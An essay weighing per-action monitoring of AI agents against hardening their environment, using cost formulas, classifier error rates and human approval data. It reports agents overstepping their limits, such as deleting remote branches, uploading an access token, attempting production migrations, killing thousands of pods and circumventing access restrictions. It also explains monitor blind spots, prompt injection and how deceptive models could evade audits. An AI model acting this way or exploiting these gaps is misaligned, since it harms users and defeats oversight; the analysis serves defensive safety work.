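# Many small AI harms: when to check each action and when to harden the system

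## Small harms and the two ways to handle them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, edit files, fill in web forms and send messages. Each use of a tool is an action. Agents now take millions of actions, and while most do no harm, a small share do minor damage. Whoever oversees an agent can look for the harmful actions and stop or correct each one, or can set up the surrounding system so that such actions can't happen or do little damage, even if nobody notices them.

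In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic gives three examples from its internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are lines of programming work stored on a shared server. An example Anthropic adapted from the log suggests how this happens. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" but may mean only the copies on the user's own machine. In another, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In the third, it attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, the live one that a service depends on.

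Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help and went further than the user intended. The company lists three other possible causes. An agent can make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Instructions planted in a web page or file can hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent can also pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. The cause matters more to the people who train the model than to the owner of the deleted branch.

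Such incidents also occur outside programming. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

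Small harms can add up. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) finds it entirely plausible that AI mistakes could do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. Each person would lose a few dollars, probably too little for most people to complain about. Carlini is not particularly worried about single failures that cost billions, since companies will presumably set up processes against them.

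### Which harms count as small

A small harm is damage from one action that would be tolerable if it happened once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a severity scale that helps separate small harms from larger ones. The company had a model grade sessions of its coding agent from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code, which is irreversible, scores 10.

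Small harms are roughly those below 7 on this scale. The cut-off is a judgement and should vary by organisation, since a hospital might not tolerate losing a single patient record, while a hobbyist could lose a whole database and start again. The deleted branches probably belong in the lower half, because colleagues often have copies and can restore them. The token is somewhat worse, though it stayed inside the company and the engineer could revoke it. The migrations could have reached 7 if they had run and destroyed data, so that incident is a small harm only if the attempt failed.

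Severity on this scale depends heavily on where the agent is working. A command that destroys data scores 0 in a scratch folder and 7 on a production database. If the database is backed up hourly, the same command permanently destroys at most an hour of records, and the repair takes some time. An overseer can therefore lower the severity of an action without changing the agent.

Reversibility matters here as much as size. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 0.8% of them, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not tell whether some of them were only simulated. It also counts irreversible actions whether or not they were harmful, and most of the emails were presumably fine.

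### Base rates and error rates

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. A check's catch rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its miss rate is the share of them it lets through. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags.

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier, a model that reads each proposed action and decides whether to block it. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions and flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. The table applies both rates to a million actions, assuming one in a thousand is overeager.

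| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| All actions | 4,826 | 995,174 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in six points to a real harm, even though the false-alarm rate is well under 1%. Harmless actions are so common that the tiny share flagged by mistake outnumbers the harmful actions caught. If harms are rarer than one in a thousand, an even smaller share of flags will be correct at the same error rates.

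The 17% miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test on. Each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because it is based on 10,000 actions. This imbalance is likely to be common, since harmless actions are easier to collect than harmful ones.

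### Detection and hardening

Per-event detection means trying to recognise individual harmful actions. A live check does this before the action runs and can block it, while a log review does it afterwards, from a record. In both cases, the command alone often doesn't show whether the action is harmful. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tries to delete it. The command is ordinary and does harm only if the job belongs to someone else. To know that, the checker needs to know what the user meant.

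Design-level hardening changes the system so that harmful actions are impossible, limited or reversible, and nobody has to recognise each one. The server could refuse branch deletions from the agent's account, or keep deleted branches for a month. The engineer could keep the token out of any file that the agent can read, or issue tokens that expire within an hour. The agent could run the migrations on a copy of the database. The engineer can take these measures without judging whether the agent has understood its instructions.

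In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) draw a similar distinction between strategies collected from fields such as nuclear and civil engineering. Structural strategies make a system robust in advance, while reactive ones detect a threat and intervene. They consider structural and passive measures the most suitable for simple systems of low value. They think reactive measures can suit a project when the detection logic is fairly cheap to build and there is enough time to intervene after a detection. Software agents often meet the first condition, but the time available to intervene depends on the action. A deletion, for example, can finish in milliseconds.

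*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) sorts safeguards by when they operate, into preventive, detective, corrective and structural mechanisms. It counts both lists of permitted tools and classifiers that screen for prompt injection as preventive, because both work before the action. In choosing between detection and hardening, however, the two need to be separated. A list of permitted tools is hardening because it excludes an action without judging it, whereas a classifier is detection because it has to be right about each case.

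Neither checking each action nor hardening the system can fully replace the other. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering actions at runtime will not usually make an agent safe if its task is poorly defined and its access to tools is broad. It still recommends runtime checks as one layer among several. That seems right, because an agent needs some access to be useful, and it can do some damage with whatever access remains after hardening.

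### How engineers rank safeguards

Chemical engineers have faced a version of this choice for half a century. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz recommends first asking whether a plant needs a hazard at all. The usual practice was to accept a hazardous process and add protective equipment to it. The paper gives the example of the toxic chemical that leaked at Bhopal, an intermediate product that was convenient but not essential to store. Much of the access that agents hold is also convenient but not essential to keep, such as a production password that is left in an agent's environment all year when the agent needs it only twice.

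Safeguards in this tradition are ranked in four categories, which Hendershot (2004) illustrates with lawn mowing in *Inherently Safer Design*. An inherent safeguard removes the hazard or reduces it to a tolerable level, as a string trimmer does by having no sharp blade. A passive safeguard leaves the hazard in place but contains it just by being there, as a mower's deck keeps feet away from the blade. An active safeguard senses a condition and responds to it, like the switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. Procedural safeguards depend on people, such as training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes. Hendershot says this order runs from most to least reliable, "usually (but not always)".

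A sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, is mostly a passive safeguard. The agent can still issue a destructive command, but the sandbox contains the effects even if no one identifies the command as destructive. If the sandbox holds no production data or passwords, it is close to an inherent safeguard. Hendershot later wrote in the engineering magazine CEP (2012) that these categories are regions along a spectrum and that the label on an appropriate design does not really matter.

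A classifier is an active safeguard. It has to evaluate each action and block the harmful ones, and it fails whenever it misclassifies an action. A human approver is a procedural safeguard, which works only while the person is paying attention.

So hardening draws mainly on the top half of the ranking, and per-event detection on the bottom half. One exception is a cap on deletions per hour. It needs a counter, which makes it active by Hendershot's definition, but it counts as hardening here because it limits damage without recognising any harmful action.

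The ranking also doesn't prove that hardening is better in a given case. Passive safeguards decay. Kletz points out that fire insulation can fall off, or that workers can remove it for maintenance and never put it back. Sandboxes have the same weakness. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring, and that any task requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The order of the lower categories can also reverse. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its classifier on high-stakes infrastructure, in effect preferring a procedural safeguard to an active one. Safeguards can also create hazards. Hendershot recalls that early air bags seriously injured or killed some small passengers in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly.

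### Spread-out and concentrated failures

Risk analysts commonly add up harms by multiplying the frequency of each kind of event by its cost. By this measure, a thousand $100 losses in a year equal one $100,000 loss. But they differ for an overseer, because the small losses leave evidence while there is still time to act on it.

A failure is spread out if its damage comes from many actions over a long period, and concentrated if the damage comes from one or a few actions or happens too quickly to be corrected in time. If the overseer carefully audits a random 1% of all actions, and each audit of a harmful action has probability r of detecting the harm, then the chance of finding at least one of n harmful actions is 1 − (1 − 0.01r)ⁿ, provided that the audits succeed or fail independently.

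With a perfect audit (r = 1) and a thousand harmful actions, the overseer has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one and should expect to find about ten. That is usually enough to show what is going wrong and roughly how often, so the overseer can then fix the cause. The other 990 or so harms go uncaught, which is acceptable because each was small. If five actions cause all the damage, the same audit has about a 5% chance of finding any of them.

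More sampling helps with that problem but not with delay. The latency of a safeguard is the time between a harmful action and an effective correction. If a review takes two days and the damage takes ten minutes, even auditing every action comes too late. Many copies of one agent can together do damage faster than reviews can correct it, for example when a faulty instruction reaches all of them in the same hour. The overseer could make each copy wait for its review before going on, but the agents would then lose most of the speed that made them worth using.

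Anthropic describes a near miss involving concentrated harm. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A live check flagged the commands before they ran. A random audit would probably have missed them, and a log review would have found them only after the jobs were gone. Much of the research on deliberately deceptive models focuses on concentrated failures, since such a model could evade a random audit by misbehaving very rarely or in many copies at once.

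All of this assumes that the auditor can recognise the harm. If r falls to 0.1, the chance of finding at least one of the thousand spread-out harms drops to about 63%, though a larger sample could make up for that. If r is zero, the chance is zero for both kinds of failure, however many actions the overseer samples and however quickly. In real audits, r can be close to zero for particular types of harm because the errors are not independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history on the server. An auditor with that blind spot may pass every similar case for the same reason.

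In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that what counts is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. Christiano bases a formal argument for retraining on this condition, but does not regard low-stakes situations as safe, because even if every large change had to happen slowly, things could get worse through thousands of small steps, none of which the people watching understood.

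## The cost comparison: when checking each action pays

Whether to check each action depends partly on cost. Manufacturers face a simpler version of this choice. A company that buys parts can inspect each one on arrival, or skip the inspection and repair the finished products that turn out faulty. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, derived a rule for choosing between the two. The same arithmetic works for AI agents once a few terms are added.

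### Deming's all-or-none rule

Suppose inspecting a part costs k₁, repairing a product with a defective part in it costs k₂, and a share p of the parts are defective. Skipping inspection then costs p × k₂ per part on average. The company has to replace defective parts either way, so that cost cancels out. Inspection is therefore cheaper if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and more expensive if p is smaller.

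Inspecting half the parts is never cheaper than the better of two options, inspecting all of them or inspecting none. If the company inspects a share s of the parts, the cost per part is s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂. This is a straight line in s, so the cost is lowest at one end, where the company inspects everything or nothing.

Deming set out the rule in the book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a training article, works through two of the book's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1 in 100. The actual rate was about 1 in 6,700, but the company tested every circuit, wasting nearly 30 cents on each of the 60 circuits in a set, or almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a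 mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 1 in 2,000 and the actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so checking every transaction saved money.

The quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis compared the rule with several manufacturing cases. Practice in those cases followed the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it.

Deming didn't want companies to settle for full inspection, however. The third point in the Deming Institute's *Deming's 14 Points for Management* begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", and he wanted managers to build quality into the product instead. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) explains that a calculation finds the best choice under present conditions, but managers may do better to change those conditions. At one company, calculations showed that an inspector should handle 60 items a day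 to reach the required reliability at the lowest cost. The company would have struggled to find enough inspectors to work at that rate, or room for them. After it improved supervision and changed some physical working conditions, the best workload tripled.

This advice doesn't always work. In several of the cases Papadakis examined, the factory spent a long time trying to improve its process enough to stop inspecting everything, and never succeeded.

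### From parts to actions

SPC for Excel lists four assumptions behind the rule: the company is dealing with one kind of part; it tests the finished product before passing it on; a defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does; and the company has spare parts to replace defective ones.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for agents. Actions vary in risk much more than circuits do, since reading a file is almost always harmless and deleting one may not be. There is usually no final test to catch a wrongly submitted form, so missing it results in whatever harm the form does, which may be greater or less than the cost of a repair. Some actions that would be harmful also have no effect, for instance because the agent lacks the necessary permission.

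The rule also has no term for inspection errors. Deming was well aware of them, and warned in the 1971 lecture that unreliable inspection can cause havoc by classing good products as defective and the reverse. For an agent, these errors have to go into the formula. Let b be the base rate, d the catch rate and H the average harm from a harmful action. Let c be the cost of one check, f the false-alarm rate and a the cost of one false alarm. A live check pays if

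b × d × H > c + f × a

The left side is the harm prevented per action, and the right side is the cost per action. Strictly, f applies only to harmless actions, but nearly all actions are harmless. With a perfect check, d is 1 and f is 0, so the condition becomes Deming's rule, b > c/H. For a log review, H should include only the harm that someone can still undo.

The costs of hardening behave differently. An engineer has to build and maintain a sandbox whether the agent takes a thousand actions or a billion. The sandbox also adds some friction to every action, because it takes time to start or lacks a tool that the agent would have used. Let N be the number of actions a month, h the share of harm that hardening removes, K its fixed monthly cost and g the friction per action. Hardening pays if

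N × b × h × H > K + N × g

Hardening has a fixed cost K, so its cost per action falls as the number of actions N grows. The cost of each check mostly stays the same unless the supplier offers a discount.

*On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a trucking company with a problem much like that of small agent harms. A driver might sign for ten cartons and leave one behind. At one terminal, 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, which cost the company about $50 each in claims. An average driver made a thousand or more trips a year, so there were at most about 4 mistakes per 1,000 trips. On those figures, even a perfect check would have saved only about 20 cents a trip in claims, which would hardly cover paying someone to count the cartons again.

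The company sent the driver a letter after every mistake. Deming compared the number of mistakes per driver with what chance would produce. Seven drivers had made 12 or more, too many to be chance, and they accounted for 18% of the total. They had unusually hard routes or very high mileage. About half of all mistakes came from drivers who had made between 5 and 11, and Deming attributed those mistakes to the system the drivers worked in. Letters to these drivers were useless, since only management could change the system.

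Deming estimated from personal experience that the system causes roughly 85% of such trouble. The share may well be higher for agents, because copies of an agent usually run the same model. If that model tends to read "clean up" too broadly, every copy does, and correcting one copy after a bad deletion doesn't fix the others.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, except for the catch rate and false-alarm rate, which come from Anthropic's early classifier. One action in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful actions do $50 of damage on average. A check costs $0.002, catches 83% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Each false alarm costs $0.05, which might cover the agent's second attempt using a different approach. Hardening costs $3,000 a month plus $0.0005 per action, and removes 90% of the harm.

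| Per month | 1 million actions | 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no safeguard | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| **Checking** | | |
| Harm prevented | $4,150 | $41,500 |
| Cost of checks | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $200 | $2,000 |
| Net gain | $1,950 | $19,500 |
| **Hardening** | | |
| Harm prevented | $4,500 | $45,000 |
| Fixed cost | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Friction | $500 | $5,000 |
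| Net gain | $1,000 | $37,000 |

Checking and hardening are equally worthwhile at just under 1.5 million actions a month. Checking is better at one million, and hardening is much better at ten million. Below 750,000, hardening doesn't cover its fixed cost.

At ten million actions, adding the check on top of the hardening would be a mistake. Hardening leaves only $5,000 of harm, and the check would cost $22,000 to prevent $4,150 of that.

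The result depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. A cost of $0.05 barely matters, but above about $0.54, checking loses money at any volume. That is roughly half a minute of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, so a check that sends its flags to a person can lose money even if the check itself is cheap.

The overseer can also do better than the table shows by applying Deming's rule separately to each kind of action, since the rule was meant for one kind of part. Suppose that 5% of actions, such as deletions and outgoing messages, cause 90% of the harm, and that the system can identify these actions by type at no cost. Checking only those 500,000 actions costs $1,100 and prevents $37,350 of harm, for a net gain of $36,250, nearly as much as from hardening. Checking the other 9.5 million would cost $20,900 and prevent only $4,150 of harm. The risky actions are worth checking even after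 hardening. If hardening reduces harm equally across all kinds of action, checking them would still prevent about $3,700 of harm for the same $1,100.

### Cheaper checks

The price of a check is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

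If the check in the example cost one-thirteenth as much, its net gain at ten million actions would rise from $19,500 to about $38,000, slightly more than the $37,000 from hardening. Doing both would gain about $37,600. These three results are too close to rank, given how rough the inputs are. At higher volumes, hardening alone again gains more than the check alone, and above about 11 million actions a month, doing both gains the most.

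Checking will cost the same as hardening once the price of checking has fallen eightfold. If the price falls 13-fold a year, that takes about ten months, but it could take longer. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year after two years. At 4.7-fold a year, the eightfold fall would take about 16 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and cites other work in which the yearly fall was about 24-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3-fold on another.

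None of these estimates measures the price of checking agents. Roodman and Bye use benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. The estimates also hold performance constant, but an overseer may have to buy a better checker each year to keep up with more capable agents, which would use up some of the saving. Hardening should get cheaper too, since models can write much of the code for it.

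Further price cuts would add little in the example. After the 13-fold fall, false alarms cost more than the checks ($2,000 against about $1,500 a month). Even a free check would gain only $39,500, because it would still miss $8,500 of harm. At that point, the overseer would do better to look for a more accurate checker. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's post expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than the price of benchmark answers, because finished work includes retries, verification and a person's approval. The same seems likely for checks, at least while people handle the flags.

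### When the base rate is unknown

The formulas require a base rate, and the overseer rarely has a good estimate of it, so the next table repeats the example with the base rate divided by five and multiplied by five.

| Base rate | Checking, 1 million actions | Hardening, 1 million actions | Checking, 10 million actions | Hardening, 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | −$1,370 | −$2,600 | −$13,700 | $1,000 |
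| 1 in 10,000 | $1,950 | $1,000 | $19,500 | $37,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $18,550 | $19,000 | $185,500 | $217,000 |

At ten million actions a month, hardening is the better choice in every row, so the overseer can harden the system without knowing the base rate precisely. At a million, the best choice is different in each row, and at the lowest base rate it is to do nothing.

An overseer needs many clean audits to show that harm is too rare for checking to pay. If an overseer carefully audits n random actions and finds no harm, the true base rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The check in the example breaks even at a base rate of about 1 in 19,000, so showing that the rate is lower would take about 57,000 audits that find no harm. At a dollar each, those audits would cost more than a month's harm in the larger example.

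The rate also has to be stable. Deming's rule applies to a process in "statistical control", meaning that its results vary only by chance. Papadakis calls it a critical assumption that no batch made while the process is out of control reaches the inspector. SPC for Excel adds that a company that has stopped inspecting must still sample often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Agents can be much less stable than a good supplier. Their base rate may jump when the developer releases a new model or when users start giving them a new type of task. Prompt injection is an even harder case, because attackers can look for whatever the overseer has stopped checking.

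One partial answer comes from manufacturing. Buyers accept parts from trusted suppliers without inspection but inspect everything from a new or doubtful supplier until the situation improves, according to manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin's blog (2017). An overseer could check every action for the first few weeks after a new model or tool arrives. The checks may cost more than they save in that period, but the overseer can use them to measure the base rate and decide whether to continue.

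### Rare, expensive harms

The $50 in the example is an average, which can be misleading when a few harms cost far more than the rest. Even in Deming's trucking company, a lost carton could be worth from $10 to $1,000 or more.

Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 harms cost $10 each and the other one costs $40,000. The average is still about $50. A million actions a month produce about 100 harms, so about nine months in ten have no $40,000 harm. An overseer who looks at a typical month will estimate the average harm at $10 and conclude that the check isn't worth its price, when at the true average it is worth nearly twice its price.

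The catch rate has the same problem, because it counts actions rather than dollars. In this case, a check that caught every $10 harm and missed every $40,000 one would have a catch rate of 99.9% but prevent only 20% of the damage. Before using a measured catch rate in the formula, an overseer should find out whether the misses include the worst cases, though this may be impossible with few real examples to test on.

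Hardening can target the expensive cases. If backups limited any single loss to $1,000, the average harm would fall from $50 to about $11, even though the number of harmful actions stayed the same. The $0.002 check would then no longer pay for itself. Limiting the worst loss is often easier than estimating how often it will happen, and I would give that more weight than the exact totals in the tables.

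Some costs are hard to put in dollars. Deming argued in 1975 that nobody can price a customer's unhappiness over a defective item, and guessed that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. He was not neutral, since he had taught them the methods. Still, a check has a known price and the harm it prevents usually doesn't, so a careless calculation will tend to favour doing too little. The formulas also add up harms as if they were separate, which fails for harms that matter only in total.

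### When someone else bears the harm

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but a company that runs an agent may count only its own. In the larger example, checking saves the company money only if the company bears more than 53% of the harm, and hardening only if it bears more than about 18%. If the company bears 10%, it will do neither, even though hardening would leave everyone combined $37,000 a month better off.

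The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares two ways to correct this. Under liability, people who are harmed can sue the company for compensation, which gives it a reason to prevent harm. Under regulation, an authority sets safety requirements in advance. Shavell says the choice between them depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

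For small harms from agents, these considerations conflict. The company knows its own agents, logs and costs much better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But Carlini's scenario, in which each person loses only a few dollars, is close to the worst case for liability. Few victims would sue, and many would never learn that an agent had caused the loss. A court case would also cost far more than most individual losses, although a class action could spread that cost among many people.

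The company's ability to pay matters less for a single small harm than for a disaster. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A small company whose agent serves millions of people could end up in that position if the losses added up and the courts held it responsible for all of them.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell models both systems and finds that neither is always better. The regulator lacks perfect information, while liability is weakened by the chance that the injurer will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using one. For agents, a regulator might require a few simple forms of hardening, such as a way to reverse payments for a month, and leave the rest to liability. An inspector can more easily confirm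 that payments are reversible than that a classifier catches 83% of harmful actions.

The same conflict can arise inside a company when the team that runs an agent pays for the checks and another team loses its branch. In a 1971 lecture, Deming mentioned a factory version of liability, in which the company pays a worker to correct an inherited defect and charges the worker who caused it. He advised caution with this. For agents, the charge should at least go to the team that chose the agent's permissions, because that team can change them.

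## Checking each action before it runs: people and classifiers

In the older form of live check, the agent proposes a command and the user clicks to approve or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began giving most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic has tested both methods on the same dangerous commands, and people did much worse than the classifier.

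### People as approvers

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. When the agent instead presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove much by itself. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. The comparison with plans is also loose, since people may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

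Settings files are better evidence, because they show users removing the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a script can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

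OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of staff using Codex, its coding agent, had pre-approved every command that begins with "python". One had pre-approved a command that starts a second agent with its safeguards off.

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

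Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the more than one thousand dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone.

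The share of dangerous commands that people rejected also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click quickly would see more of them. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no code of their own to lose, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% probably overstates how well the classifier handles subtler cases.

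In real use, the gap looks smaller. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that scored at least 7 on the severity scale. The figure was 2.4% for auto mode, as the classifier is called in Claude Code. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for the most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer who switches to checking each command by hand when working on production infrastructure. That habit alone would raise the rate of severe harm under manual approval.

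### Why people miss rare harms

Besides getting tired, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiments to show this, by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which people searched for a target that was only sometimes present. They missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half the searches, and 30% when one was present in 1% of them. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

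*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also produced more false alarms.

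The exact percentages don't apply to agents, because reading a command is different from searching a picture. The effect is still likely to matter, because harmful actions probably account for much less than 1% of the prompts a user sees.

Human reviewers also have more to check when agents produce more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Reviewers there look at a proposed code change before it joins the shared code, so this is a live check, though on a larger unit than a single action. From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

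The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and reviewers mostly handled the extra work by approving changes without comment. The company filled the gap with automated reviewers, which covered about 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%.

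Developers did not revert a larger share of changes afterwards. Perhaps the lost human reviews hadn't been preventing much damage, or the automated reviewers replaced them well enough. He and colleagues say the share of changes reverted is a coarse measure because it misses defects that nobody reverts. Small harms are especially likely to be among those defects.

In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* finds a more mixed pattern. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, but it is much larger for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people running many agents at once. The review rate for their changes fell from about 50% in early 2024 to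 below 30%.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode avoids asking the user about most actions. Anthropic described the original design in March 2026, and the basic order is still the same:

1. The program applies the user's own rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Actions that these allow run immediately. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code, including the Python rules described above.
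2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, apart from edits to some protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
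4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the classifier still objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue without working around the block.
6. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

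The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, and tool output because an attacker can plant instructions there. When Anthropic added both back in a test, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that read only the commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

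This design leaves the classifier without some of the information it needs. In the "cancel my job" case, it doesn't receive the list of jobs, so it can't determine whose job the agent picked. Anthropic has since added some of the missing information. For example, before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the program checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

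Anthropic warns that a user's own rules, even narrow ones, can also let a destructive command through if it starts as expected but ends with something the user didn't foresee. Users can instead send almost all shell commands through the classifier, but they then wait longer for each one.

If the classifier gives no usable answer, the program blocks the action, so an outage stops work but doesn't let unchecked actions run. The program is now less cautious when an agent running with no user present reaches the limit on denials. In March, it would shut down the agent. Now it refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it removes a limit on how many times an unattended agent can attempt blocked actions.

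### Errors at each stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together. It measured them on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
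| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage only checks actions the filter has flagged, so it can remove a flag but can't add one. This reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. The rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% comes from only five or six of the 52 overeager actions, so its true size is uncertain.

To see whether the exchange is worthwhile, suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful. A million actions then include 100 harmful ones.

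| Per million actions | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

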